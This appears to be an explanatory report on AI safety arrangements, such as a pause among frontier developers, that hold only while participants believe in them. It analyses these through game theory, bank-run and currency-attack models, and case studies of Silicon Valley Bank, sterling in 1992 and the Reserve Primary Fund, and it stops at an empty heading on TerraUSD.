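# AI safety mechanisms that work only while participants believe in them

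## What it means for a safeguard to depend on belief

A promise among rival companies to hold back a dangerous product depends on belief. Each company keeps the promise partly because it expects the others to, so once that expectation is gone, the promise protects nobody, even if nothing else has changed. A lock on a server-room door, by contrast, keeps an intruder out whatever anyone believes about it.

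A *belief-dependent safeguard* is a protection that stops working when participants stop expecting it to work, even if nothing physical has changed. A *participant* is anyone whose choice to stay in or leave an arrangement affects whether it holds, such as a bank depositor, a company or a state. Many proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safer fit this description, particularly those that rely on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) restraining themselves.

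We can test whether a safeguard depends on belief by imagining that the belief is removed while every physical fact stays the same, then asking whether the protection remains. We call this the removal test. The physical facts stay fixed only until the belief is removed. Whatever people do afterward, such as withdrawing their savings or restarting a training run, is part of the test's result.

Medical researchers have run something very close to the removal test. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes experiments in which patients on an intravenous drip receive a painkiller either openly or without knowing it. Both groups get the same drug, so the difference in pain between them comes from belief. Nobody can run such a trial on an agreement between states, so for AI safeguards the removal test has to remain a thought experiment, and careful people can disagree about what the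 result would be.

### What participants have to believe

AI proposals rest on at least three different beliefs, which are easy to run together under the word "trust".

One such belief is that others will comply. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026, within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development. Huamani and Chan (2026) write in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but they are racing each other, so their proposals depend on mutual collaboration and to some extent on regulation. A developer that joins a pause and later suspects its rivals of cheating still has the same machines and staff, and much less reason to hold back.

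Participants may also have to believe that the evidence is sound. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running. Suppose two states agree to limit the size of their training runs and use these statements to check each other. If one state suspects that the other has extracted a chip's secret signing key, it will no longer trust the statements, even if every signature is genuine. Engineers can examine whether the key is safe, and its safety does not depend on what either state believes.

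Self-reporting depends on companies believing that they won't be punished for honesty. A company that tells a regulator about an accident has to expect that the report won't lead to a lawsuit or be used against it by a competitor. One harsh response to an honest report could stop other companies from reporting, even if the reporting rules stay the same. Pledges from other companies to report would do little to restore trust, because companies would be worried about how the people who receive the reports will respond.

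### When confidence is enough

Whether more confidence would help depends on what each party stands to gain. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, is useful here mainly for distinguishing two situations that look the same to an outsider.

In a *coordination game*, each party's best choice is to do what it expects the others to do. The version closest to a safety promise is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) assigns each hunter a payoff of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both hunters go for the stag and one in which both go for hares.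 Both hunters prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to go for hares should do the same.

If *p* is the probability that the partner stays, waiting for the stag is worth 4*p* and a hare is worth 3, so a hunter should wait only if *p* is above 75%. In a larger group, each member has to seem more reliable than that. Suppose six companies face the same payoffs, and a single defection ruins the result for everyone. If each company thinks each of the other five is 90% reliable, and treats them as independent, the chance that all five stay is about 59%, and leaving is the better choice. Each would have to seem about 94% reliable to make staying worthwhile. The numbers are only an illustration, and real companies watch each other, but a group of fairly trustworthy parties can still fail in this way.

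In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each party gains by breaking the agreement even if sure that the others will keep it. In the usual story, police hold two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Changing one number turns the stag hunt into this game. Let a hunter who slips away from a loyal partner get 5 instead of 3:

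| One party's payoff | Other party keeps the promise | Other party breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise (either game) | 4 | 0 |
| Break it, coordination game | 3 | 3 |
| Break it, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

Breaking the promise is now worth 3 + 2*p*, which exceeds 4*p* for every probability *p*, even *p* = 1, so the only equilibrium left is for both parties to break it.

A second test, the certainty test, is whether a party would keep the promise if it were certain that all the others would. If it would, anything that raises its confidence in the others helps. Otherwise the promise needs enforcement, because more confidence wouldn't change what the party does. The two cases also differ when one party moves first. When the hunters choose one after the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the first can set out for the stag and the second will follow. In a prisoner's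 dilemma, the second player takes the benefit of the first player's cooperation and doesn't cooperate in return. So if one company visibly slowed down first, rivals that pass the certainty test would slow down too, but rivals that fail it would use the chance to get ahead.

If the parties expect to deal with each other indefinitely, the threat of ending all future cooperation can make honesty the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. But that threat is a form of enforcement, and it works only if the parties can see who cheated. The certainty test should include such retaliation among the consequences of breaking the promise.

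It isn't obvious that developers would keep to a pause in AI development even if each believed the others would. A developer certain that everyone else had stopped could take the market by carrying on in secret, and Huamani and Chan list profit motives and competition, both domestic and global, among the obstacles to slowing down. But a developer that expected further development to cause a catastrophe would expect to lose by continuing, even if all the others had stopped. Either kind of company would say "We will slow down if the others do", so such public statements do little to show which kind it is. A group may well contain both kinds, and one company of the first kind can be enough to undo the pause, because a party that would rather cooperate will still defect if it knows that its counterpart will.

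Coordination also needs more than private conviction. *Common knowledge* means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows. This matters in a coordination game because a company stays in if it expects its rival to stay, and the rival's choice depends on what it expects of the company. The September statements therefore had an effect before any lab had slowed down, since no lab could still suppose that it alone favoured a slower pace. They made it common knowledge that the labs had said they favoured one, but did not make the labs' intentions common knowledge.

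### Merton's bank and Soros's markets

The idea that a belief can make itself true is old, but the sociologist Robert Merton gave it its modern name in his essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the view come true. In his example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that the Last National Bank, an imaginary but sound institution, is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and their withdrawals make it insolvent. This doesn't happen in nature, where predictions about Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. Merton also saw that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. Similarly, a developer that quits an AI pause because it expects others to quit will look far-sighted when they do.

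Merton wrote mainly about racial prejudice in the United States, and he doubted that education or good will could break self-fulfilling beliefs without a change in institutions. His hopeful example was banking. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the four years around the 1929 crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began insuring deposits. Congress passed other banking laws in the same period, so the drop can't be attributed to insurance alone.

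Later evidence makes the parable look somewhat exaggerated. Biggs reports that runs did push sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but finds little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail permanently. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic. Solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, continued to trust them. This is mildly encouraging for any arrangement whose members can inspect each other's records.

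The investor George Soros has been developing a related idea, called *reflexivity*, since 1987. In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, Soros (2014) credits Merton, the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Karl Popper with earlier versions. His premises are that people's views of a situation they take part in are always partly wrong, and that those views change the situation through people's actions. People think both to understand the world, which Soros calls the cognitive function, and to change it, which he calls the manipulative function, and each function affects the other.

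Soros adds a continuing loop to Merton's account. Merton's example ends once the rumour has made itself true, but in a market the feedback can run for years, sometimes correcting people's errors and sometimes enlarging them. For example, a company with an overpriced share can issue new shares at that price and so raise its earnings per share, which makes the price look justified. When critics called reflexivity obvious, Soros replied that the crux is that "market prices can influence the fundamentals" (quoted in a 2008 review in The New York Review of Books).

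For safeguards, this means that confidence can affect an arrangement's strength as well as its survival. Developers that trust a slowdown might cancel chip orders and pay for inspectors, which would make leaving harder. They might equally stop checking on one another, which would make the agreement weakest when it is most trusted. Merton's parable does not allow for that second possibility.

Economists have mostly found the term "reflexivity" too loose to use. Robert Solow of MIT doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations, in which several unknowns determine one another. Solow's jibe reflects a real objection. If prices and earnings depend on each other, an economist can write down both relations and solve them, so a new word adds nothing. Soros answers that people inside a market don't know the equations and act on mistaken versions of them. But he also concedes that reflexive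 feedback loops "have not been rigorously analyzed". And he applies the word so broadly, to marriage, the euro crisis and a person alone reflecting on who they are, that it rules out very little.

Some scholars have been kinder. *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* (2013) treats the pairing of the two functions as an important analytical contribution. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, tries to supply the missing precision. He defines a reflexive system as one containing agents with goals who perceive their surroundings, act on them, and revise their own model of how those surroundings respond, but who can't learn reliably because the system is too complex. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because its rule never changes. The definition makes clear which systems count as reflexive, but it doesn't cover when confidence will hold and when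 it will break.

### Self-fulfilling beliefs and bluffs

A belief is self-fulfilling if holding it makes it true. If every company expects a pause to hold, and each passes the certainty test, the pause holds and the expectation was correct. A bluff can also work, but the belief it relies on stays false. For example, an alarm company's sticker may keep thieves away from a house that has no alarm.

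A pause and a bluff both fail the removal test, but they differ in what happens when everybody learns how the protection works. British drivers, in an example from Biggs, know that they keep left only because everyone else does, and they still keep left. (For this reason, Biggs doesn't count the rule as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and keeps that term for cases in which people mistake the cause.) A pause could work the same way, with companies keeping to it even though they know it rests on mutual expectation. A bluff stops working once people know it is a bluff. If a developer says its monitoring catches every attempt at misuse when it catches half, the claim may deter some people until somebody publishes the real figure.

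The two can also occur together. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days from trading international postal coupons. The coupon trade was a bluff that Ponzi never attempted, but for a while investors did receive their returns, because he paid earlier investors with money from new ones. Each payment drew in more people. Seventeen people had invested by January, and about twenty thousand invested in July. The scheme collapsed after a newspaper discovered Ponzi's earlier arrest for fraud.

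Most real safeguards work partly through belief and partly without it. A lock physically stops some burglars and deters others who assume it is a good one. Attestation relies on working cryptography and on a reputation that may exceed what anyone has tested, and an agreement built on it also depends on each member expecting the rest to stay. For such safeguards, the removal test measures how much of the effect remains, much as the painkiller trials do. If the members of an agreement lost faith in one another, inspectors would still have their count of the chips in a data centre, but there might be nobody left who would act on it.

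## How doubt alone can bring down a sound bank

In Merton's parable, a false rumour ruins a sound bank, but the parable doesn't explain why a depositor who knew the rumour was false would join the queue. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains this with a mathematical model. A *run* is a rush to leave in which each departure gives those who remain more reason to leave. In the model, a run can destroy a bank whose investments are all good, even though every depositor is reasoning correctly.

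### A bank with 100 depositors

The bank's vulnerability comes from something useful that it does. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example of 100 people who each have 1 to invest. The only available investment is worth 1 if sold early and 2 if held to the end. A quarter of the people will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, and nobody can check afterwards whether the need was real. Someone who invests alone therefore gets 1 if they need the money early and 2 if they don't.

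A bank can reduce that risk. It takes in all 100 units, invests them, and promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need to withdraw do so, the bank sells 32 units to pay them (25 × 1.28). The remaining 68 units double to 136, and each of the 75 people who waited gets 136/75, or about 1.81. The average payout is a little lower than if everyone had invested alone (1.68 instead of 1.75), but cautious people will accept that in return for a larger payout if they have to withdraw early.

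The trouble is that the other 75 can withdraw early too. If a fraction *f* of all depositors withdraws, the bank has to sell 1.28*f* of its investments, and each person who waits gets

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*).

| Early withdrawals out of 100 | Payout to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 1.44 |
| 56.25 | 1.28 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

Waiting is no better than withdrawing once this payout falls to 1.28, which happens at *f* = 56.25%. This is the *tipping point*. If a larger share withdraws, everyone else is better off withdrawing too. Since 25 people withdraw in any case, only 32 of the other 75 need to join them to pass it. The money runs out at about 78% (100/1.28), and anyone still waiting then gets nothing.

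Calm and panic are both equilibria because depositors who expect either one act in ways that bring it about. If everyone expects 25 withdrawals, the other 75 depositors wait. If everyone expects a run, everyone tries to withdraw, and about 78 collect 1.28 each while the rest get nothing. The investments are equally good in both cases. Depositors in the run receive 1 each on average, although any of them could have had at least 1 for certain by never joining the bank. As Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* notes, a panic may be irrational for the group and still entirely rational for each person in it.

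A depositor who doesn't need the money early passes the certainty test, because she would wait if she were sure that the others would. Small doubts don't change that, since she still does better by waiting if she expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25. A run on a calm bank starts only if something greatly changes nearly everyone's expectations at once, so it has to be something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that the bank is performing poorly. Even readers who know that the story is wrong may withdraw, because they expect other readers to act on it. For the same reason, it makes sense for a bank to have a lobby large enough to keep queues off the street, where passers-by may conclude that a run has begun.

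The promise of 1.28 also makes the bank fragile. If the bank paid only 1 for an early withdrawal, those who waited would get 2 × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *f*), which is 2 no matter how many people left, so nobody would have a reason to run. But then people could do just as well by investing alone. In this example, a government guarantee or a credible limit of 25 early withdrawals would remove the panic equilibrium and keep the 1.28.

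### Why a run starts when it does

Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't determine which of its two equilibria will occur. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, found the same gap in theories of currency crises, where speculators sell a currency until its government gives up defending a fixed exchange rate. By most accounts, Europe's system of linked exchange rates was vulnerable to attack for at least two years before it gave way in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Saying that speculators expected such a crash doesn't explain it unless one can also explain why they didn't expect it a year earlier. Because the theory doesn't cover what changes speculators' beliefs, it also can't show whether a tax on currency trades would prevent crises.

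Morris and Shin traced the problem to an assumption about knowledge. In the older models, everyone sees the exact state of the economy, and this is common knowledge, so speculators can all switch from calm to panic together. Morris and Shin instead gave each speculator a *private signal*, a reading of the economy's strength with its own small error. However small the errors are, only one equilibrium remains, in which speculators always attack if the economy's strength is below a critical level and never attack if it is above.

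Some currencies are so weak that the government would give up even if nobody attacked. A speculator whose reading of the currency's strength falls well inside that range will attack regardless of what the others do. One with a slightly higher reading knows that many others probably have readings inside the range and will attack, so she attacks too. That gives the speculator with the next-highest reading a reason to attack, and the same reasoning continues upward. Similar reasoning works downward from currencies so strong that an attack could never pay, and the two meet at a single reading, below which speculators attack and above which they don't.

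The extreme cases may almost never occur, but they still determine what people do in the cases between them. Morris and Shin write that a "grain of doubt" can be enough to cause a crisis. Even if every speculator knows the economy is not hopeless, a crisis can follow if some suspect that others think it is.

### What it costs to leave

A simple version of this result applies to any arrangement that participants can leave. Suppose an arrangement of strength *s* survives if the share of participants who leave is below *s*. The payoff from leaving is 1 − *t* if the arrangement falls and −*t* if it survives, where *t* is between 0 and 1. The payoff from staying is 0.

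If everyone knows *s* exactly, and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, as in the bank. Someone who leaves alone loses *t*, so staying is best if all the others stay. Someone who joins a general exit gains 1 − *t*, so leaving is best if all the others leave. Now suppose each participant has a private reading of *s* with a small error.

1. Everyone leaves if their reading is below a certain line and stays if it is above. We need to find the line.
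2. Take a participant whose reading is exactly on the line. She has no idea whether her reading is higher or lower than most, so for her the share of others with lower readings is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
3. The people with lower readings are the ones who leave. The arrangement falls if their share is at least *s*, and the probability of that is 1 − *s*.
4. Leaving is therefore worth (1 − *s*) − *t* to her.
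5. On the line, leaving and staying must be equally good, so (1 − *s*) − *t* = 0, which gives *s* = 1 − *t*.

With private signals, the arrangement falls whenever *s* is below 1 − *t*. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives the general condition, which allows a gain of any size. It corrects an error that the economist Frank Heinemann found in a formula in Morris and Shin's 1998 paper. In that paper, a speculator at the threshold for attacking put the chance of a collapse at one half regardless of the currency's strength. The same kind of reasoning works with two players, the case Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme solved in 1993.

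Even a weak arrangement can hold if participants lose enough by leaving. If they lose 0.2, the arrangement falls whenever its strength is below 0.8, so even one that could survive the departure of three-quarters of its participants will collapse. If they lose 0.6, it falls only when its strength is below 0.4. An arrangement with a strength of 0.5 therefore falls in the first case and holds in the second.

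Part of this protection is indirect, because each participant knows that the others face the cost too and expects fewer of them to leave. Extra strength can also work through expectations. In Morris and Shin's currency example, when speculators' readings are very accurate, larger reserves deter attacks only by changing what speculators expect of one another.

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, added private signals to Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank. They needed a new proof because a depositor's incentive to run grows with withdrawals only until the bank is about to run out of money. After that it weakens, since someone who joins a longer queue is less likely to be served. They too found a single threshold of investment quality below which depositors run. Except at very bad banks, depositors who run do so only because they fear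 that others will. A more generous early payment raises the threshold and makes runs more likely, so a bank that accounts for this risk should promise less than it would if panics were impossible.

In a pause among frontier developers, *t* might be a deposit that a company forfeits by leaving, and the gain of 1 might be a head start when the pause collapses. But the formula assumes that leaving brings no gain if the pause holds. If a developer instead gains *g* by training in secret while its rivals wait, leaving is worth (1 − *s*) + *s* × *g* − *t* to the participant on the line, and the pause collapses whenever *s* is below (1 − *t*)/(1 − *g*). With *t* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. If *g* is larger than *t*, developers fail the certainty test, so reassurance can help only when the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating.

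### News that everyone hears

Suppose one company hears privately that a rival has restarted a large training run. It may wait and investigate. If the same report is on the front page, the company also has to consider how everyone else in the pause will react to it.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, put a number on this difference. In their model, each person wants to act in line with the truth and also in line with what others do, and *r*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the others. Everyone sees one public report and has one private signal. If α is the precision of the public report (one divided by the variance of its error) and β is the precision of the private signal, people give the public report a weight of

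α / (α + β(1 − *r*)).

When the public report and the private signal are equally precise and people care only about the truth (*r* = 0), each gets a weight of one half. If people care equally about the truth and about matching others (*r* = 0.5), the public report gets two-thirds and the private signal one-third. At *r* = 0.8, the public report gets five-sixths. This is rational because a public report is evidence about both the truth and what everyone else has just heard, whereas a private signal is much poorer evidence about the others. But a mistake in a public report pushes everyone the same way, while private mistakes tend to cancel out.

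Advertising provides some indirect evidence for this. Michael Chwe, whose work Morris and Shin describe in *Global Games*, studied the exceptionally high price per viewer of Super Bowl advertisements. He found that the advertisers who pay extra for large audiences sell products that people prefer to buy if others do, such as a type of computer or a brand of beer. Sellers of goods like batteries have no such reason to pay for an audience that knows how large it is.

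Public news can also stop a panic. Morris and Shin argued in 1998 that the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the peso worked more because it was so public than because of its size. But their 2002 paper, *Social Value of Public Information*, shows that making public information more accurate can leave a group worse off if its members are already well informed. A reply to that paper is subtitled "Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con". The 2002 model partly supports that view, because more accurate public information does harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information.

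Precise public news causes a different problem for the formula *s* = 1 − *t*. Morris and Shin show in *Global Games* that the single outcome depends on private signals being accurate enough compared with public ones. When public news is too precise, calm and panic both become possible again. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* raises the related objection that people who need to coordinate often produce public information themselves, most obviously through market prices, and can then use it to coordinate. *Speculative attacks* extends the 1998 result to other kinds of error in the private signals, and even to some uncertainty about how others will behave, but the objection about prices is separate.

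AI developers watch one another's product launches and read the same leaks, so the objection probably applies to them. If it does, a cost of leaving, *t*, below 1 would not rule out a panic. It would still make one harder to start, because a participant should leave only if she thinks the probability of collapse is greater than *t*. She leaves at a cost of 0.2 if she thinks collapse is more than 20% likely, and at a cost of 0.6 if she thinks it is more than 60% likely. This rule holds whether or not there is a single equilibrium, so it is safer to rely on than the exact threshold.

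### Whether the failed banks were sound

Bank records fit the panic story less well than the models might suggest. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason found in 2003 that banks' real weaknesses, rather than panicking depositors, explain the failures of the Great Depression. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) extended this work to the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. The early decades are the most useful because deposit insurance has, since the 1930s, prevented many of the runs that might have destroyed sound banks. A sample of modern failures would therefore be biased towards banks that were weak anyway.

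Correia and colleagues could predict bank failures from published accounts, which would be impossible if runs struck sound banks at random. Failing banks typically had several years of rising losses, often after a period of rapid lending, and had come to rely on expensive funding. When the researchers compared a bank that failed within a year with one that didn't, their statistical model gave the failing bank the higher risk score about 86% of the time for the period before deposit insurance, and between 90% and 95% of the time for the modern period.

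Runs were common before deposit insurance, when failing banks lost an average of 13% of their deposits immediately before they closed, compared with 2% after insurance was introduced. But the failures that involved runs were just as predictable as those that didn't. Bank examiners at the time attributed less than 2% of failures to runs and other shortages of cash, and most of the rest to losses, fraud or economic conditions.

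Correia and colleagues also found that, before deposit insurance was introduced, failed banks' assets eventually fetched an average of 52% of their stated value. This suggests that most of these banks were insolvent before any run began. How many were solvent depends on how much value the failure itself destroyed, for instance through hurried sales. Runs on weak but solvent banks account for less than 8% of the failures if failure destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed 20% of a bank's value. The researchers regard both assumptions as extreme. In *Bank Failures*, a later review of the evidence, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) again conclude that failures with and without runs almost always result from poor finances.

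This is strong evidence against the account in which a rumour destroys a healthy bank. It is weaker evidence against Goldstein and Pauzner's model, in which panics also strike banks that are already weak. Correia and colleagues accept that the predictability of failures fits such models. They argue against these models mainly by pointing to the low value of the failed banks' assets, but that argument depends on an assumption about how much of the assets' value the failures destroyed.

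Belief may also matter more than the headline finding suggests. Banks in the worst 5% on both solvency and funding had just over a 25% chance of failing in the following three years, so most of them survived at least that long. The researchers' forecasts explain about 40% of the variation in the national failure rate, and panic may explain part of the rest, along with whatever the banks' accounts missed. Biggs reports that some sound banks suspended withdrawals during a run and later recovered, and a study of failures leaves those banks out. Even when a bank is already insolvent, a run often determines the day it closes.

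Correia and colleagues also conclude that runs tended to come late. Attentive depositors would have left these banks long before, since the warning signs were in published accounts. A quiet period is therefore poor evidence that an arrangement is strong. A pause in AI development could hold for years because its members weren't looking closely, then fail quickly once they did.

It is less clear how far the rest of the banking evidence applies to AI. Diamond's investment is worth 2 at the end whatever the depositors believe, and real loans also have some value that doesn't depend on belief. A mutual promise to slow down has much less value of its own, because each member benefits mostly from the others keeping it, so it may be more vulnerable to pure panic than the banks were. It can also have real weaknesses, such as inspectors who can't find a hidden data centre.

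## Five financial collapses and how each one spread

The models of bank runs predict when participants will leave, but they omit much of how a run unfolds, such as who doubts first, how the others find out, and how the defenders of the promise respond. Five financial collapses between 1987 and 2023 show some of this.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Like every bank, Silicon Valley Bank promised customers that they could have their money back at any time, but deposit insurance covered very little of that money. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits only up to $250,000, and more than half of the bank's deposits came from companies funded by venture capital, many of which kept millions there. *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, puts the uninsured share at about 94% of deposits, compared with an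 average of 41% at large banks.

The rest of the promise depended on bonds. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised, much of which it put into government-backed mortgage bonds with ten years or more to run. The bonds carried almost no risk of default, but they lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let the bank keep recording most of them at roughly what it had paid, as long as it could hold them until they matured. If it sold some, it would generally have to revalue the rest. The recorded values therefore made sense only if depositors stayed, because a bank losing its deposits can't wait ten years for its bonds to pay out.

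The bank disclosed the losses in its accounts, investors began betting against its shares in April 2022, and the Financial Times wrote about its bonds in February 2023. Yet on 1 March, 23 of the 24 stock analysts who covered the bank still rated its shares "buy" or "hold".

The run began after Silicon Valley Bank tried to repair its finances. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would raise $2.25 billion by selling new shares. That day Silvergate, a bank that served cryptocurrency firms, announced that it was closing. Depositors took Silicon Valley Bank's announcement as a sign of distress, and each knew that the others had read it too. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day and didn't have the cash or collateral to pay, so California's banking regulator closed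 it on the morning of 10 March.

Nothing in recent American banking had been as fast, as the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) shows:

| Bank | Insured share of deposits | Share withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 6% | 25%, and 62% more due the next day | 1 day |
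| Signature Bank, 2023 | 10% | 20%, and 9% more due the next business day | 1 day |
| First Republic, 2023 | 32% | 57% | 7 to 14 days |

The St. Louis Fed doubts that smartphones explain most of the speed of Silicon Valley Bank's run. Large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s, and an official at the time of Continental's run described its depositors doing so. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were unusually closely connected. Many had the same venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to withdraw, and they messaged one another during the run. A comparison of seven runs can't fully separate the effect of those connections from that of low insurance coverage, though Continental's coverage was also low and its run took much longer.

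In May 2026 the FDIC published *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, a staff study of depositors' transactions at three banks. According to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*, the largest 0.5% of depositors held 39% of the money at Silicon Valley Bank. Banking Dive reports that 74% of these top depositors ran. At all three banks, the largest depositors were more likely to run even after the researchers allowed for how much of their money was uninsured. Long-standing customers were somewhat less likely to run, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of deposit size. Most ordinary customers whose deposits were fully insured stayed.

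The government then guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. In *Bank Failures: The FDIC's Systemic Risk Exception*, Labonte (2026), of the Congressional Research Service, puts the cost at $16.7 billion. The depositors who rushed to withdraw their money on 9 March therefore saved nothing, but they could not have known that at the time. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, which fits the evidence from earlier failures that runs mostly strike weak banks. But the losses had been visible for months, and the bank survived until its depositors all paid attention to them on the same day.

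### Sterling, September 1992

Silicon Valley Bank ran out of money. A government defending its currency can usually do more, but it gives up because the defence causes too much harm.

In 1992 Britain belonged to the European exchange-rate mechanism, whose members promised to keep their currencies within set limits of one another. The British government could support the pound by buying pounds with its foreign currency reserves, or by raising interest rates so that holding pounds paid more. But Britain was in a recession, and higher rates also made loans and mortgages more expensive. Speculators could see from the unemployment figures that it would be hard for the government to keep rates high.

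Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, argues that how much a government suffers under attack determines whether attacking is worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the promise is worth 10 to the government, and that defending it does 4 units of harm in quiet times, plus 1 for every tenth of the speculators who sell. The government then gives up if more than 60% of them sell. If unemployment rises and the quiet-time harm goes up to 8, it gives up if more than 20% sell. The promise's strength *s* in the earlier formula has dropped from 0.6 to 0.2, although the government has just as much foreign currency as before. If the quiet-time harm rises above 10, the government gives up even if nobody sells.

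Speculators also had little to lose, because anyone who sold pounds could buy them back at almost the same price if the defence succeeded. The cost of a mistaken attack, *t* in the earlier formula, was therefore close to zero. At *t* = 0.05, a currency falls whenever its strength is below 0.95.

Raising interest rates is a poor defense against a sudden attack on a currency. If investors see a 50% chance that a currency will lose 10% of its value within a week, they expect to lose 5% by holding it. To offset that, the government would have to pay about 5% a week, or roughly 260% a year. Raising the annual rate by five percentage points adds less than 0.1% a week, which barely compensates investors but still exposes borrowers to the full increase.

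The attack followed this logic. As investors sold pounds in September, the government bought them. On the last day it announced two interest rate rises within hours, then took the pound out of the mechanism that evening. The rises were meant to show resolve, but they also added to the strain that speculators already thought the government couldn't bear for long. Afterwards the pound fell and the government cut interest rates, which shows how much it stood to gain by giving in. The rest of the mechanism came under attack too, and by the following summer its members had widened most of the limits so far that little of the original promise remained.

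Economists still disagree about whether the crisis had to happen. In *The Logic of Currency Crises*, Obstfeld models governments that respond to markets and finds that an arbitrary shift in expectations can make a fairly credible exchange rate fragile. In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, Krugman (1996) replied that the 1990s provided weaker evidence for self-fulfilling crises than some researchers had claimed. He pointed out that a needless crisis is very hard to distinguish from one that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable. Britain's recession makes his caution persuasive here. But those worries were largely about how long the government would tolerate the economic harm of defending the pound, so even on Krugman's reading, the speculators' bets depended as much on its willingness to defend the pound as on its ability.

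### The Reserve Primary Fund, September 2008

A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it for short periods to companies and governments. In 2008 American money market funds aimed to keep each share worth exactly $1, and many investors treated them like bank accounts, although they were uninsured. The Reserve Primary Fund in New York had $65 billion in assets. The law firm BLB&G, which sued on behalf of the fund's investors, says the managers sold it as "safe" and "conservative" and criticised competitors for "reaching for yield".

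The fund also held $785 million in debt from the investment bank Lehman Brothers, about 1.2% of its assets. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, says the fund could not meet withdrawal requests that day. On Tuesday the fund's share price fell below $1, which fund managers call "breaking the buck". The Los Angeles Times' *Money market fund 'breaks the buck' on Lehman IOUs* (2008) reported that the new price was 97 cents and that the fund's assets had fallen by more than 60% since Sunday.

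The drop to 97 cents a share reflects the run as well as the Lehman loss. If the Lehman debt was worth nothing and all investors had shared the loss, each share would have lost about 1.2 cents. If investors with 60% of the money had already claimed a full dollar per share, the entire loss would have fallen on the remaining $26 billion, at about 3 cents a share. An investor who expected others to leave therefore had a good reason to go first, even though Lehman's bankruptcy left 98.8% of the fund's assets unaffected.

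The managers tried to slow the run by taking up to seven days to pay. The SEC later alleged that they also withheld important facts from investors, the fund's trustees and ratings agencies, and misrepresented the support their company would provide. InvestmentNews' *The Reserve to halt redemptions on funds* (2008) reports that by Friday the managers were asking to suspend withdrawals from both the Primary Fund and the firm's U.S. Government Fund, citing "unprecedented requests" at each.

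Lehman's bankruptcy had not made US government debt riskier. Investors might have fled the second fund because they no longer trusted any fund's promise of a fixed $1 share price, or because they no longer trusted this fund's manager. Distrust of the manager seems likelier, since investors elsewhere were moving money from funds that lent to companies into funds that held government debt. Investors had both kinds of doubt that week, and could have either even if their own fund had lost nothing.

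The promise of a fixed $1 share price made the damage worse. If the fund's price had normally moved between 98 cents and $1.02, investors would have seen a 1% loss as an ordinary bad day. Because the price was supposed to stay at exactly $1, they had no experience of small losses to compare this one with.

### TerraUSD, May 2022

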